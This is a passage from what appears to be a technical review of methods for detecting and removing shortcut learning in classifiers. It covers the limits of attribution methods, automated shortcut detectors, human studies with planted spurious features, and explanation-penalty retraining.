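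The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose a user has to decide between two claims about how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly. For a watermark, the claims might be that changing a pixel has no effect and that it changes the output by at least some amount ε. The user sees only the attribution and can apply any decision rule, including a random one. Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting "no effect", and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting "an effect", each for the least favorable model that fits the claim. Then

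specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a total above 1, which a coin toss (0.5 + 0.5) or always answering "an effect" (0 + 1) already achieves.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behavior near x and choose any score. They then bend the function farther away, between x and the baseline, until the attribution equals that score. The function g, which rises early and then levels off, is an example of such a bent function. They can therefore construct two models that behave differently near x but have the same score. The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood of x and that the class of models includes such bent functions. Reasonably large networks built from ReLU units, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs, satisfy the second condition.

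The guarantee concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, the researchers trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test treated each pixel as a separate feature, so it is weak evidence about a tag that covers hundreds of pixels.

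Whether an attribution is wrong also depends on the question it is used to answer. Suppose the feature in the example is the visibility of a hospital tag, with 0 meaning no tag. Removing the tag completely lowers the output of both f and g by 1, as the attribution indicates. The attribution is misleading only about small changes in visibility, and an engineer worried about a tag usually wants to know the effect of removing it.

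This reassurance also fails when there is more than one feature. For example, a model might output the larger of two signals, one from the tag and one from the bones. If both signals equal 1, SHAP with a baseline of zero gives each a score of 0.5. But removing only the tag leaves the output at 1, because the signal from the bones is still 1.

### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then test it directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, the user can try many values of that feature and run the model on each. Suppose the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user samples n values at random from an interval of width δ. The test never reports an effect when there is none, and it detects an effect of size ε with probability

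1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the term in the inner brackets is 0.6. Five queries then give a detection probability of about 92%, since 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels under the same conditions, the researchers calculate that reaching more than 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 queries. The user also has to know which ten pixels to vary, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Repeated queries can confirm or reject a suspected shortcut, but trying every combination of pixels is not a practical way to find an unknown one.

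### Finding candidates and testing them

Newer detectors first list possible shortcuts and then change the input to see which ones affect the model.

Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (August 2026) does this for text. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious, such as the presence of a negation. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* then keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

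The system then tests whether the classifier uses these patterns. It first checks the classifier's predictions. One language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls significantly, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted rewrites and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94.

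They applied this to MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and ten passed the statistical filter. The rewrites confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining. Removing one kind of word overlap between the sentences lowered the predicted probability of "follows" by 15 percentage points.

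The pattern with the strongest correlation, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten but failed the test on both networks. Removing it still lowered the probability by about 7 points on average. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in its data, which is true in general but may not explain this result.

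*UNMASK* gets its candidates from a language model's reading of the data, not from an explanation of the classifier, and uses the rewrites to test whether the classifier depends on them. This can uncover patterns that simpler searches miss. In a dataset of toxic comments, the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, whereas the ten patterns from *UNMASK* included terms for six of the eight demographic groups the dataset tracks. But the MNLI biases were already well known, and the language model may have encountered published descriptions of them, so finding them again is weak evidence that *UNMASK* could find an unknown shortcut. It also can't find shortcuts that no simple piece of code can express, such as a writing style. And because the rewrites often remove several patterns at once, the measured effect may overstate the importance of each.

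For images, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the effect of removing parts of an image as the explanation. Their vision transformer divides each image into 196 patches, called tokens. They remove one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class drops. A vision transformer can process any number of tokens, so the removed one needs no replacement. Most other networks need something in place of the missing patch, such as a gray square, and may react to the replacement.

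To decide whether an influential token is suspicious, they use a box that a person has drawn around the object. One of their scores divides the largest drop from a token outside the box by the largest drop from a token inside it. A value above 1 means that the most influential token is outside the box. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public benchmark, the method picked out watermarks that nobody had specified in advance. In a conventionally trained model, the classes with the highest average scores for correctly classified images were "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35).

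These scores don't always indicate a shortcut. When Kang and colleagues examined high-scoring images, they found some badly drawn boxes and some objects so small that they filled a single token. They did not validate the scores on models with known shortcuts. The method would miss a watermark inside the box, and it could miss a blurred background because removing one blurred patch leaves the others in place.

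They also removed the tokens that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Removing the top one lowered the conventionally trained model's confidence by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the top token in their own ranking. Their method was certain to produce the larger drop here, because it ranks tokens by the size of that drop. The result for 20 tokens is more informative, because removing tokens together can have effects that single removals don't reveal. Confidence then fell by 0.11 with Grad-CAM's ranking and 0.20 with theirs.

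Explanations can also suggest candidate shortcuts without anyone specifying what to look for, as Bolaños and colleagues showed in September 2026 with their audio classifiers. They silenced short segments of each clip to find which ones affected the prediction, and kept only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a language model summarized the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring sounds. A sound stayed on the list if at least three of the audio-language models agreed on it.

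The system named three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. For the applause classifier, five of the six models produced "laughter", and for the car classifier, five produced "male speech". For the bird classifier, which had learned to use wind, the system gave only "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the clips to identify the wind.

None of these sounds appeared on the lists for the clean classifiers, but that is a weak control because the clips for those classifiers did not contain them. The dog classifier is a better control. Its training clips contained ticking clocks, but it had not learned to use them, and the system did not list clocks for it. This single case does not show how often the system would list a sound just because it is common in the clips. To establish that the other classifiers relied on the listed sounds, Bolaños and colleagues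 had to test them on clips without those sounds.

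## Do people find planted shortcuts when they are shown explanations?

Software can find traces of a shortcut in explanations that look ordinary to people. To learn what people notice, researchers train a classifier with a known fault, show participants its predictions and explanations, and ask them about the model. The best-known early study used the wolf classifier.

### The wolf experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right on eight, but it labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The researchers asked whether the student trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's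 explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

The experiment had no control group. Every student saw the photographs twice, first without explanations and then with them, and being asked a question again may lead people to doubt their first answer. A second group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many students name snow anyway. The two mistakes already pointed to the snow, which may be why 12 students named it from the predictions alone. The explanations probably caused much of the rise, but we can't tell how much.

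*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used the same order in a larger study. Users predicted a model's outputs, reviewed the examples they had learned from, this time with explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. The paper attributes any improvement to the explanations. Reusing the same inputs rules out differences in difficulty as a cause, but people may also improve with practice.

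Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people on the two newsgroup classifiers, one of which used words like "Posting". Crowd workers without machine learning expertise saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions on a few posts and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They did this well with LIME and somewhat less well with a simpler explanation method. But no group made the choice without explanations, as Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*.

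### Four controls

Suppose that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, and 60% of participants name the tag after seeing saliency maps. To interpret that figure, a researcher needs several comparisons:

- A group that sees the same images and predictions without explanations shows how many people would find the tag anyway. If 55% of this group name it, the maps added little.
- A group that sees a placebo explanation, such as a map computed from the image without using the classifier, shows whether any map would have helped by making people look more carefully.
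- A clean model shows how often people report a shortcut that the model does not use. If 60% also name the tag for the clean model, the maps are causing false alarms.
- Participants who have not heard about the tag show whether the explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut.

### Rating a faulty model

Adebayo and three colleagues included a clean model in their 2020 study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs with predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated whether each model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

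One faulty model was trained on photographs in which each dog breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The other three cases were a model with random weights in its last layer, a model trained on random labels, and a sound model that had to classify breeds it had never seen.

The researchers concluded that people relied mainly on the predicted labels and not on the maps. This fits the other three faults well, because the predicted breeds were visibly wrong, but it fits the background shortcut less well. The researchers tested that model on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its predictions were unlikely to reveal the shortcut. Most participants also noticed something in its maps, which they said did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

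Participants' ratings depended on the kind of map. With SmoothGrad, the average was 3.77 for the clean model and 1.98 for the model with the background shortcut. With input gradients, the averages were 3.88 and 2.35. With Integrated Gradients, they were 2.81 and 3.05, so those maps did not help participants tell the two models apart.

The paper does not describe a group that saw only predictions. Participants could see that the beagles were all standing in canyons, and some may have rated the model lower for that reason. But this can't easily explain the differences between the kinds of map, since the canyons were equally visible with every kind.

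### Telling half the participants what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added a group without explanations and varied what people knew. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of influential training images, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The median ratings were as follows:

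| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Contaminated model, not told | Contaminated model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made participants who had not been told about the signals more doubtful of the contaminated model, although the researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for this group. The model's median rating was 4 with predictions only and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The paper reports that all three ratings were significantly lower than those of the predictions-only group.

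The negative conclusion applies a stricter standard, whether people rejected the model. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it is not a rejection. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the signals and saw TCAV scores. The study does not show whether an engineer whose rating drops from 4 to 3 would investigate further or deploy the model anyway.

Ratings of the clean model help to separate justified doubt from general doubt. Among participants who had not been told, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV correctly rated the clean model higher, with a median of 4 against 3 for the contaminated one. Those who saw influence rankings gave both models a median of 3, so the rankings may simply have made people more cautious. The drop with the other two methods could also partly come from having something extra to inspect. The study had no placebo explanation to test this,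 and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle it.

A rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone noticed a shortcut. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Someone could also reject a model for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants for their reasons but used the ratings in the statistical analysis.

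### Asking which features the model uses

Sixt and colleagues therefore asked participants directly whether particular features mattered to the model. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differed in leg position. When the leg position was ambiguous, one animal was more likely to be red and the other blue, so color helped predict the label. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the label, but it provided no information beyond the leg position.

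To check what the model had learned, the researchers changed one feature at a time. Changing the legs reversed the prediction for 41.7% of images, changing the color for 7.1%, and changing the background for 2.6%. Color changes mostly moved the model's score in a consistent direction, while background changes moved it at random.

The researchers compared three displays. One group saw a baseline with no explanation beyond the model's outputs: a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by how strongly the model favored one animal over the other. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that show what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's internal activity, with the matching regions highlighted in example images.

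Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main tests in advance. They collected 240 responses and kept 192 after removing people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The percentages of correct judgments were:

| Display | Participants | All five features | Legs | Color | Background |
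|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |

Participants shown concept explanations did worse than random guessing (50%). They even did worse than if they had called every feature irrelevant (40%), since two of the five features were. Their written answers suggest this was because the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they could not tell whether the model was using its color, shape or rotation. The researchers removed more people from the concept group (21 of 80) than from the baseline group (9 of 80), but removing confused participants should have raised the concept group's score, if anything.

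Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the baseline overall, but they helped with color, the planted feature that was hardest to find from the predictions. That comparison was not among the registered tests, so it needs repeating, but the gap of 23 percentage points remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The counterfactual group made more mistakes about the background, partly because the counterfactuals changed it slightly even though the model did not use it in any consistent way. The researchers found this change by measuring the images with a second network. Of the 21 participants who reported seeing the change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

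These participants had an advantage over the engineer with the knee X-rays, because the questions listed the features they should consider.

### Predicting the model's answers

Someone who understands a shortcut should be able to predict how the model will classify new images. Alqaraawi and colleagues used this test with 64 people and a network trained on ordinary photographs, without a planted shortcut. People who saw saliency maps for the example images correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The maps drew participants' attention to particular features but did little to help them predict the answers.

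Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger version of the wolf experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. Each person took part in only one condition, which avoided the original experiment's order problem. Six groups saw explanations from different attribution methods, one group saw no explanations, and a placebo group saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier.

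The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped. They used three tasks. One was a new version of the wolf and husky experiment, another was to distinguish two families of leaves, and the third was to predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. These are some of the scores:

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
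|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the wolves and huskies, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers in the last session, compared with 62.9% for people who saw no explanations and 61.4% for people who saw placebo maps. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants could not succeed by recognizing the animals alone. This is much better evidence that a map can help people work out an unknown shortcut than the original experiment was. But the study did not include a model without the shortcut, so it does not show whether the maps would also lead people to suspect the snow when a classifier ignores it.

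The choice of method mattered, since the gains from input gradients and Integrated Gradients on this task were not statistically significant. The choice of task mattered even more, since none of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. Highlighted snow is enough to suggest the rule, but when a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model is using the ear's shape, color or size.

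In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is limited because there were only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. But it is consistent with Sixt's study, where participants struggled to separate an animal's color from its shape. Saliency maps are unusually well suited to showing a planted tag because the tag has its own place in the image. A shortcut based on the color or texture of the object itself would be harder to recognize from a map.

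### When the map contains the answer

When participants miss a shortcut, the explanation may have left it out, or the participants may not have understood the explanation. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to separate these possibilities by adding an "oracle" explanation, an artificial map drawn by simple rules to indicate the right answer, not to describe how the network worked.

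In the main task, participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labeled as buses or trains. For each new image, participants chose the model that was more likely to be right. The oracle always highlighted the image differently for the two models in a way that gave away the answer.

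Participants without explanations chose correctly 67.8% of the time. Those who had the oracle for both the examples and the test images scored 75.6%, which was not a significant improvement. They interpreted the highlighting in widely different ways, even though it followed simple rules. Participants scored 80.0% when they saw SmoothGrad maps only with the examples, and 48.9% when they also saw them with the test images. Neither score differed significantly from 67.8% after correction for multiple comparisons, although the 48.9% came close.

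If people often choose wrongly even when the map contains the answer, a poor result with a real method does not prove that the method left the answer out. The cause could be the reader, the instructions or the way the researchers drew the map. This study is too small to show that the oracle was useless, since 43 people took part across seven settings, or about six per setting. The 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 9 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so a large benefit remains possible.

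The participants' descriptions suggest that the oracle may have helped. When asked how the models differed, 5 of the 12 people with the oracle said that one responded to cars, compared with 1 of 6 without explanations and 3 of 24 with real maps. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring would change a model's answer, and the maps may have distracted them. Five of the 6 participants without explanations noticed that blurring did not change negative answers, but only 3 of the 24 with real maps did.

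A study of planted shortcuts could use the same idea by showing one group the ideal map, with only the tag highlighted. If that group named the tag and a group with SmoothGrad maps did not, the failure would be due to SmoothGrad. If neither group named it, we would learn little about SmoothGrad. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had no group that saw ideal maps, so we cannot tell from its middling ratings how much of the problem lay in the explanations.

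### Practitioners looking for faults

Participants in most of these studies saw a fixed set of images and explanations, but a developer can choose what to look at. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine learning practitioners examining a bird classifier. In the interface, they could view saliency maps, lists of the features the model used most often, and a table of which species the model confused.

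The researchers had planted several faults in the model. It recognized one woodpecker species by the cactus beside it, which caused visible errors because some test photographs of that woodpecker had no cactus. It also recognized hooded mergansers by the water around them, but its answers were correct because the test photographs had water too.

Participants found 3.5 faults on average, but they generally did not consider that the model might have used a shortcut to make a correct prediction unless the researchers prompted them. They started from the table of confused species and investigated the errors. A few noticed suspicious features while investigating something else, or saw "water" in the list of common features. Some assumed that whatever a map highlighted in a correctly classified image was relevant to the task. One participant decided from a few images that the model depended too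 much on color, looked for confirmation, and stopped searching.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the maps and lists contributed. It is useful because it shows where people look. A developer who only investigates errors may never open the explanation that would reveal a shortcut like the water.

### Explanations in words

Some recent studies use written explanations. In *DEXTER* (2025), a system wrote reports about classifiers trained with and without a planted gender bias, with the unbiased classifiers serving as controls. The researchers asked 100 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each report reflected whether the classifier was biased. Because the question mentioned bias, the study tests whether a report communicates a known shortcut, not whether people would have discovered it.

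Asking people whether an explanation was useful can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They found explanations generated separately, after the answer, most helpful and the model's own reasoning traces least helpful. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. The study did not involve planted shortcuts, but a plausible explanation of a faulty classifier could reassure people in the same way.

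### Software that reads the explanations

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have also simulated the participants in software. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of models with nearly equal validation accuracy but test accuracies at least 5 percentage points apart. A simulated user marked any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation as untrustworthy and picked the model that depended less on such features. LIME's explanations led to the right choice more often than those of the rival methods. But the simulated user was given a list of the artificial features in advance, so the experiment tested only known shortcuts.

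*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) instead trains one algorithm to do a task from examples with explanations and another from examples without them, then compares the two. Im and colleagues report that the results were similar to those of people on the corresponding tasks, and that LIME helped significantly. They also note that one task used artificial data with only two variables, which is far from what developers face. Like Cardozo and colleagues' detector, such an algorithm may pick up patterns that people miss.

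A language model can read explanations without such training. In the 2026 experiments by Bolaños and colleagues, a language model read descriptions of the sounds that mattered to an audio classifier and picked out those that recurred, such as laughter for a classifier of applause. Researchers could test how much the explanations contributed by giving the same language model descriptions of the complete clips. It might still name laughter as a likely shortcut, because laughter and applause often occur together. *UNMASK* shows that a language model can suggest shortcuts from the training data alone.

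*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares guesses made with and without an explanation. A predictor sees a question, a model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. It then guesses again with an explanation of the original answer. Testing people this way would have the same order problem as the wolf experiment, but researchers can query a software predictor afresh each time, so its first guess can't affect its second.

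## How does penalizing an explanation retrain a model?

Once a shortcut is known, a developer can mark where it appears in the training images and retrain the classifier with a penalty on explanations that highlight those regions. Since the developer already knows the shortcut, the explanation only has to provide a way to make the model rely less on the marked regions.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the penalty that most later versions build on. They reasoned that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behavior, forcing the explanation to agree with expert knowledge should change the behavior too. They used the input gradient because it is fast enough to compute for every training example at every step. On small images of digits, a gradient took about 0.00005 seconds, while a LIME explanation took 1.5 seconds.

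### The three terms of the loss

Training minimizes the sum

L = Σₙ −log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [ mₙ,d · ∂/∂xₙ,d Σₖ log pₙ(k) ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the training examples, d the input features, k the classes and i the model's parameters θ. The model assigns probability pₙ(k) to class k for example n, whose correct label is yₙ.

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability.

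The second term is the explanation penalty. The mask value mₙ,d is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes only gradients on irrelevant features. The derivative is the input gradient of the summed log-probabilities, and squaring it penalizes positive and negative gradients equally.

The third term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and so makes the model's output change more smoothly. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

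The masks can differ between examples, and an example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. If the masks cover every feature, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every part of the input. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that this penalty is close to double backpropagation, a 1992 technique for improving accuracy on new data.

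Held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because a model that uses the shortcut would score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. In most of their experiments this meant setting λ₁ to 1,000, and a value ten times larger or smaller made little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the cross-entropy has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

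### Two models with the same prediction

A model with two features shows what the penalty adds. Its probability for class 1 is p = σ(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At x = (1, 1), the weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) both give a score of 4 and a probability of about 0.982. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy is about 0.018 for both, so fitting the label does not favor either pair of weights. Weight decay penalizes (1, 3) less, since 1² + 3² = 10 and 4² + 0² = 16.

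Suppose feature 2 is the hospital tag and the mask marks it as irrelevant. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the score is 1 − 2p, or about −0.964. Multiplying this by w₂ gives the derivative with respect to the tag. The penalty is the square of that result, which before scaling by λ₁ is (−0.964 × 3)² ≈ 8.36 for the weights (1, 3) and 0 for the weights (4, 0).

Summing over the classes makes the penalty much larger here. With log p alone, the factor would be 1 − p ≈ 0.018 and the penalty only about 0.003, because a confident model's probability for its chosen class barely changes with the input. Ross and colleagues found the sum slightly more stable than the predicted class alone, but both performed comparably.

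The example also shows why the penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones. The model with weights (4, 0) depends entirely on feature 1, yet the derivative of p with respect to that feature is only about 0.07. A rule that required a large gradient would penalize this model for being confident. Nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, but an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero.

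However, shrinking all the weights together lowers the penalty, because the penalty doesn't measure one feature's weight relative to another's. Dividing the weights (1, 3) by ten gives (0.1, 0.3), which cuts the penalty from 8.36 to about 0.0035 but still puts three times as much weight on the tag as on feature 1. Only the cross-entropy, which rises to 0.51, discourages this shrinking.

### Swatches in the corner

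Ross and colleagues first tested the loss on 5 × 5 pixel images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same color and the three pixels in the middle of the top row had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained on the labels alone consistently learned the corner rule. When the loss also penalized reliance on the corner pixels, the networks switched to the top-row rule.

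Getting the networks to switch rules took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included masked examples. Over a wide range of settings in between, the networks used a mixture of the two rules, so a weak penalty may reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it.

The best-known test is Decoy MNIST, which adds a gray 4 × 4 swatch to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The swatch's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y in the training images, so it reveals the label, but it is random in the test images. Without swatches, the network scored 98% on the training data and 96% on the test data. With them, it scored 99.6% on the training data and 55% on the test data. After the researchers masked the swatches and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level of the network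 trained on ordinary MNIST.

In a third test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they masked the flower measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same with or without them in the test data.

These results come from shifted test sets, so they show a change in behavior and not just in the gradients. But the conditions were easy, because the masks covered the spurious feature exactly and the remaining features were enough to classify the examples. A developer with such masks could erase the swatches instead. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that removing a known spurious correlation from the data is simpler and more effective than penalizing it. Ross and colleagues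 preferred a penalty because human masks may be imprecise, and erasing everything under a mask could destroy useful information.

### Searching for another rule without masks

Masks require someone to know what is irrelevant. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation:

1. Train a model on the labels alone.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training data, and mask every feature whose gradient is at least a set fraction of the largest one. They often used 0.67, which selected 2% to 5% of the gradient values.
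3. Train a new model with these masks.
4. Add the new model's most important features to the masks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then inspects the models and chooses the one that bases its predictions on the best reasons. On the 5 × 5 images, the second model learned the top-row rule without any human masks, and the third was no better than guessing because no rule was left. On the flower and tumor data, the first model relied heavily on the flowers, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy returned to normal after one repetition, but by the last repetition some networks had started using the swatches again.

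The procedure is one of the few ways to penalize an unknown shortcut, but it depends on an expert recognizing the better model from its explanations. The experiments did not test whether people could do this. The researchers could tell which models were better because they had test sets with a shifted distribution.

The procedure also fails if the first model uses all the features at once. In the two-feature example, the gradients are proportional to the weights. If the first model's weights are (1, 3), the procedure masks only the tag, and the next model has to use feature 1. If they are (2, 2), it masks both features, and the next model has no other feature to use.

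Ross describes the same failure in data where either of two features alone would separate the classes, but the network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Ross proposes training several models together and penalizing the squared cosine similarity of their input gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In that example, this produced one model for each feature.

### Penalizing groups of features

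A mask over pixels cannot separate an object's color from its shape. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, an explanation method that scores groups of features. It splits the network's class scores into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

The part β comes from a chosen group of features, and γ is everything else. The method carries both parts through the network layer by layer. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target value, and the target is zero for an irrelevant group. The method computes β during the forward pass, so training needs no second derivatives. The gradient penalty needs them because it contains a derivative that training must differentiate again.

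The researchers tested the method on color by giving each MNIST digit its own color in the training data and inverting the colors in the test data. A single pixel reveals color but not shape, so they penalized the importance of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about the digits' shapes, but it still misclassified most of them.

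They also planted words in movie reviews. When "the" appeared only in positive reviews and "a" only in negative ones, accuracy on unaltered reviews was 57.8% without the penalty and 68.2% with it.

Their most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images contained a colorful patch, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created masks automatically by finding regions whose color differed from skin. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for a network trained on the labels alone, 0.89 with the contextual decomposition penalty and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. Because of memory limits, they used small batches and a low learning rate for the gradient penalty, and they could not search widely for good settings, so 0.75 may understate how well that penalty can perform.

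Training without the images that had patches gave an AUC of 0.88, so the patches had done little measurable harm to this network and no repair could have gained much. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports a similar pattern. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, and contextual decomposition to 97.1%. But on skin images without patches, accuracy was 88.4% with no penalty, 88.1% with the gradient penalty and 87.9% with contextual decomposition.

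### A gradient of zero at every training point

The gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, and a gradient describes the model's behavior only very close to each one. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can satisfy the penalty perfectly and still depend on the masked feature.

For example, let x₂ be 0 when an image has no hospital tag and 1 when it has one. Suppose the tag contributes

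g(x₂) = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

to the model's score. The derivative is 6x₂ − 6x₂², which is zero at both 0 and 1. The penalty is therefore zero for every training image, although adding the tag raises the score by 1. Multiplying g by 100 would raise the score by 100 and still leave the penalty at zero. All the change happens between 0 and 1, where there are no training images.

The curve has to bend to go from flat to steep and back to flat, so a strong enough limit on bending would rule it out. Heo and colleagues proved a version of this for Gaussian process regression, a statistical method in which the user's assumptions about smoothness are explicit. They set the gradient for the irrelevant feature to zero at every training point. When that feature moved by δ, the prediction still changed by at least an amount proportional to

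δ · α/β

where α/β is the average of 1/ℓ² and ℓ is the distance over which the function typically varies. (This β is a parameter of the smoothness assumption, not the contextual decomposition score.) The bound is small only if ℓ is large, which means the function must be very smooth.

The same effect appeared in a small neural network trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position was relevant. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it. But weight decay smooths the response to all features, so it can also weaken the response to those the model needs.

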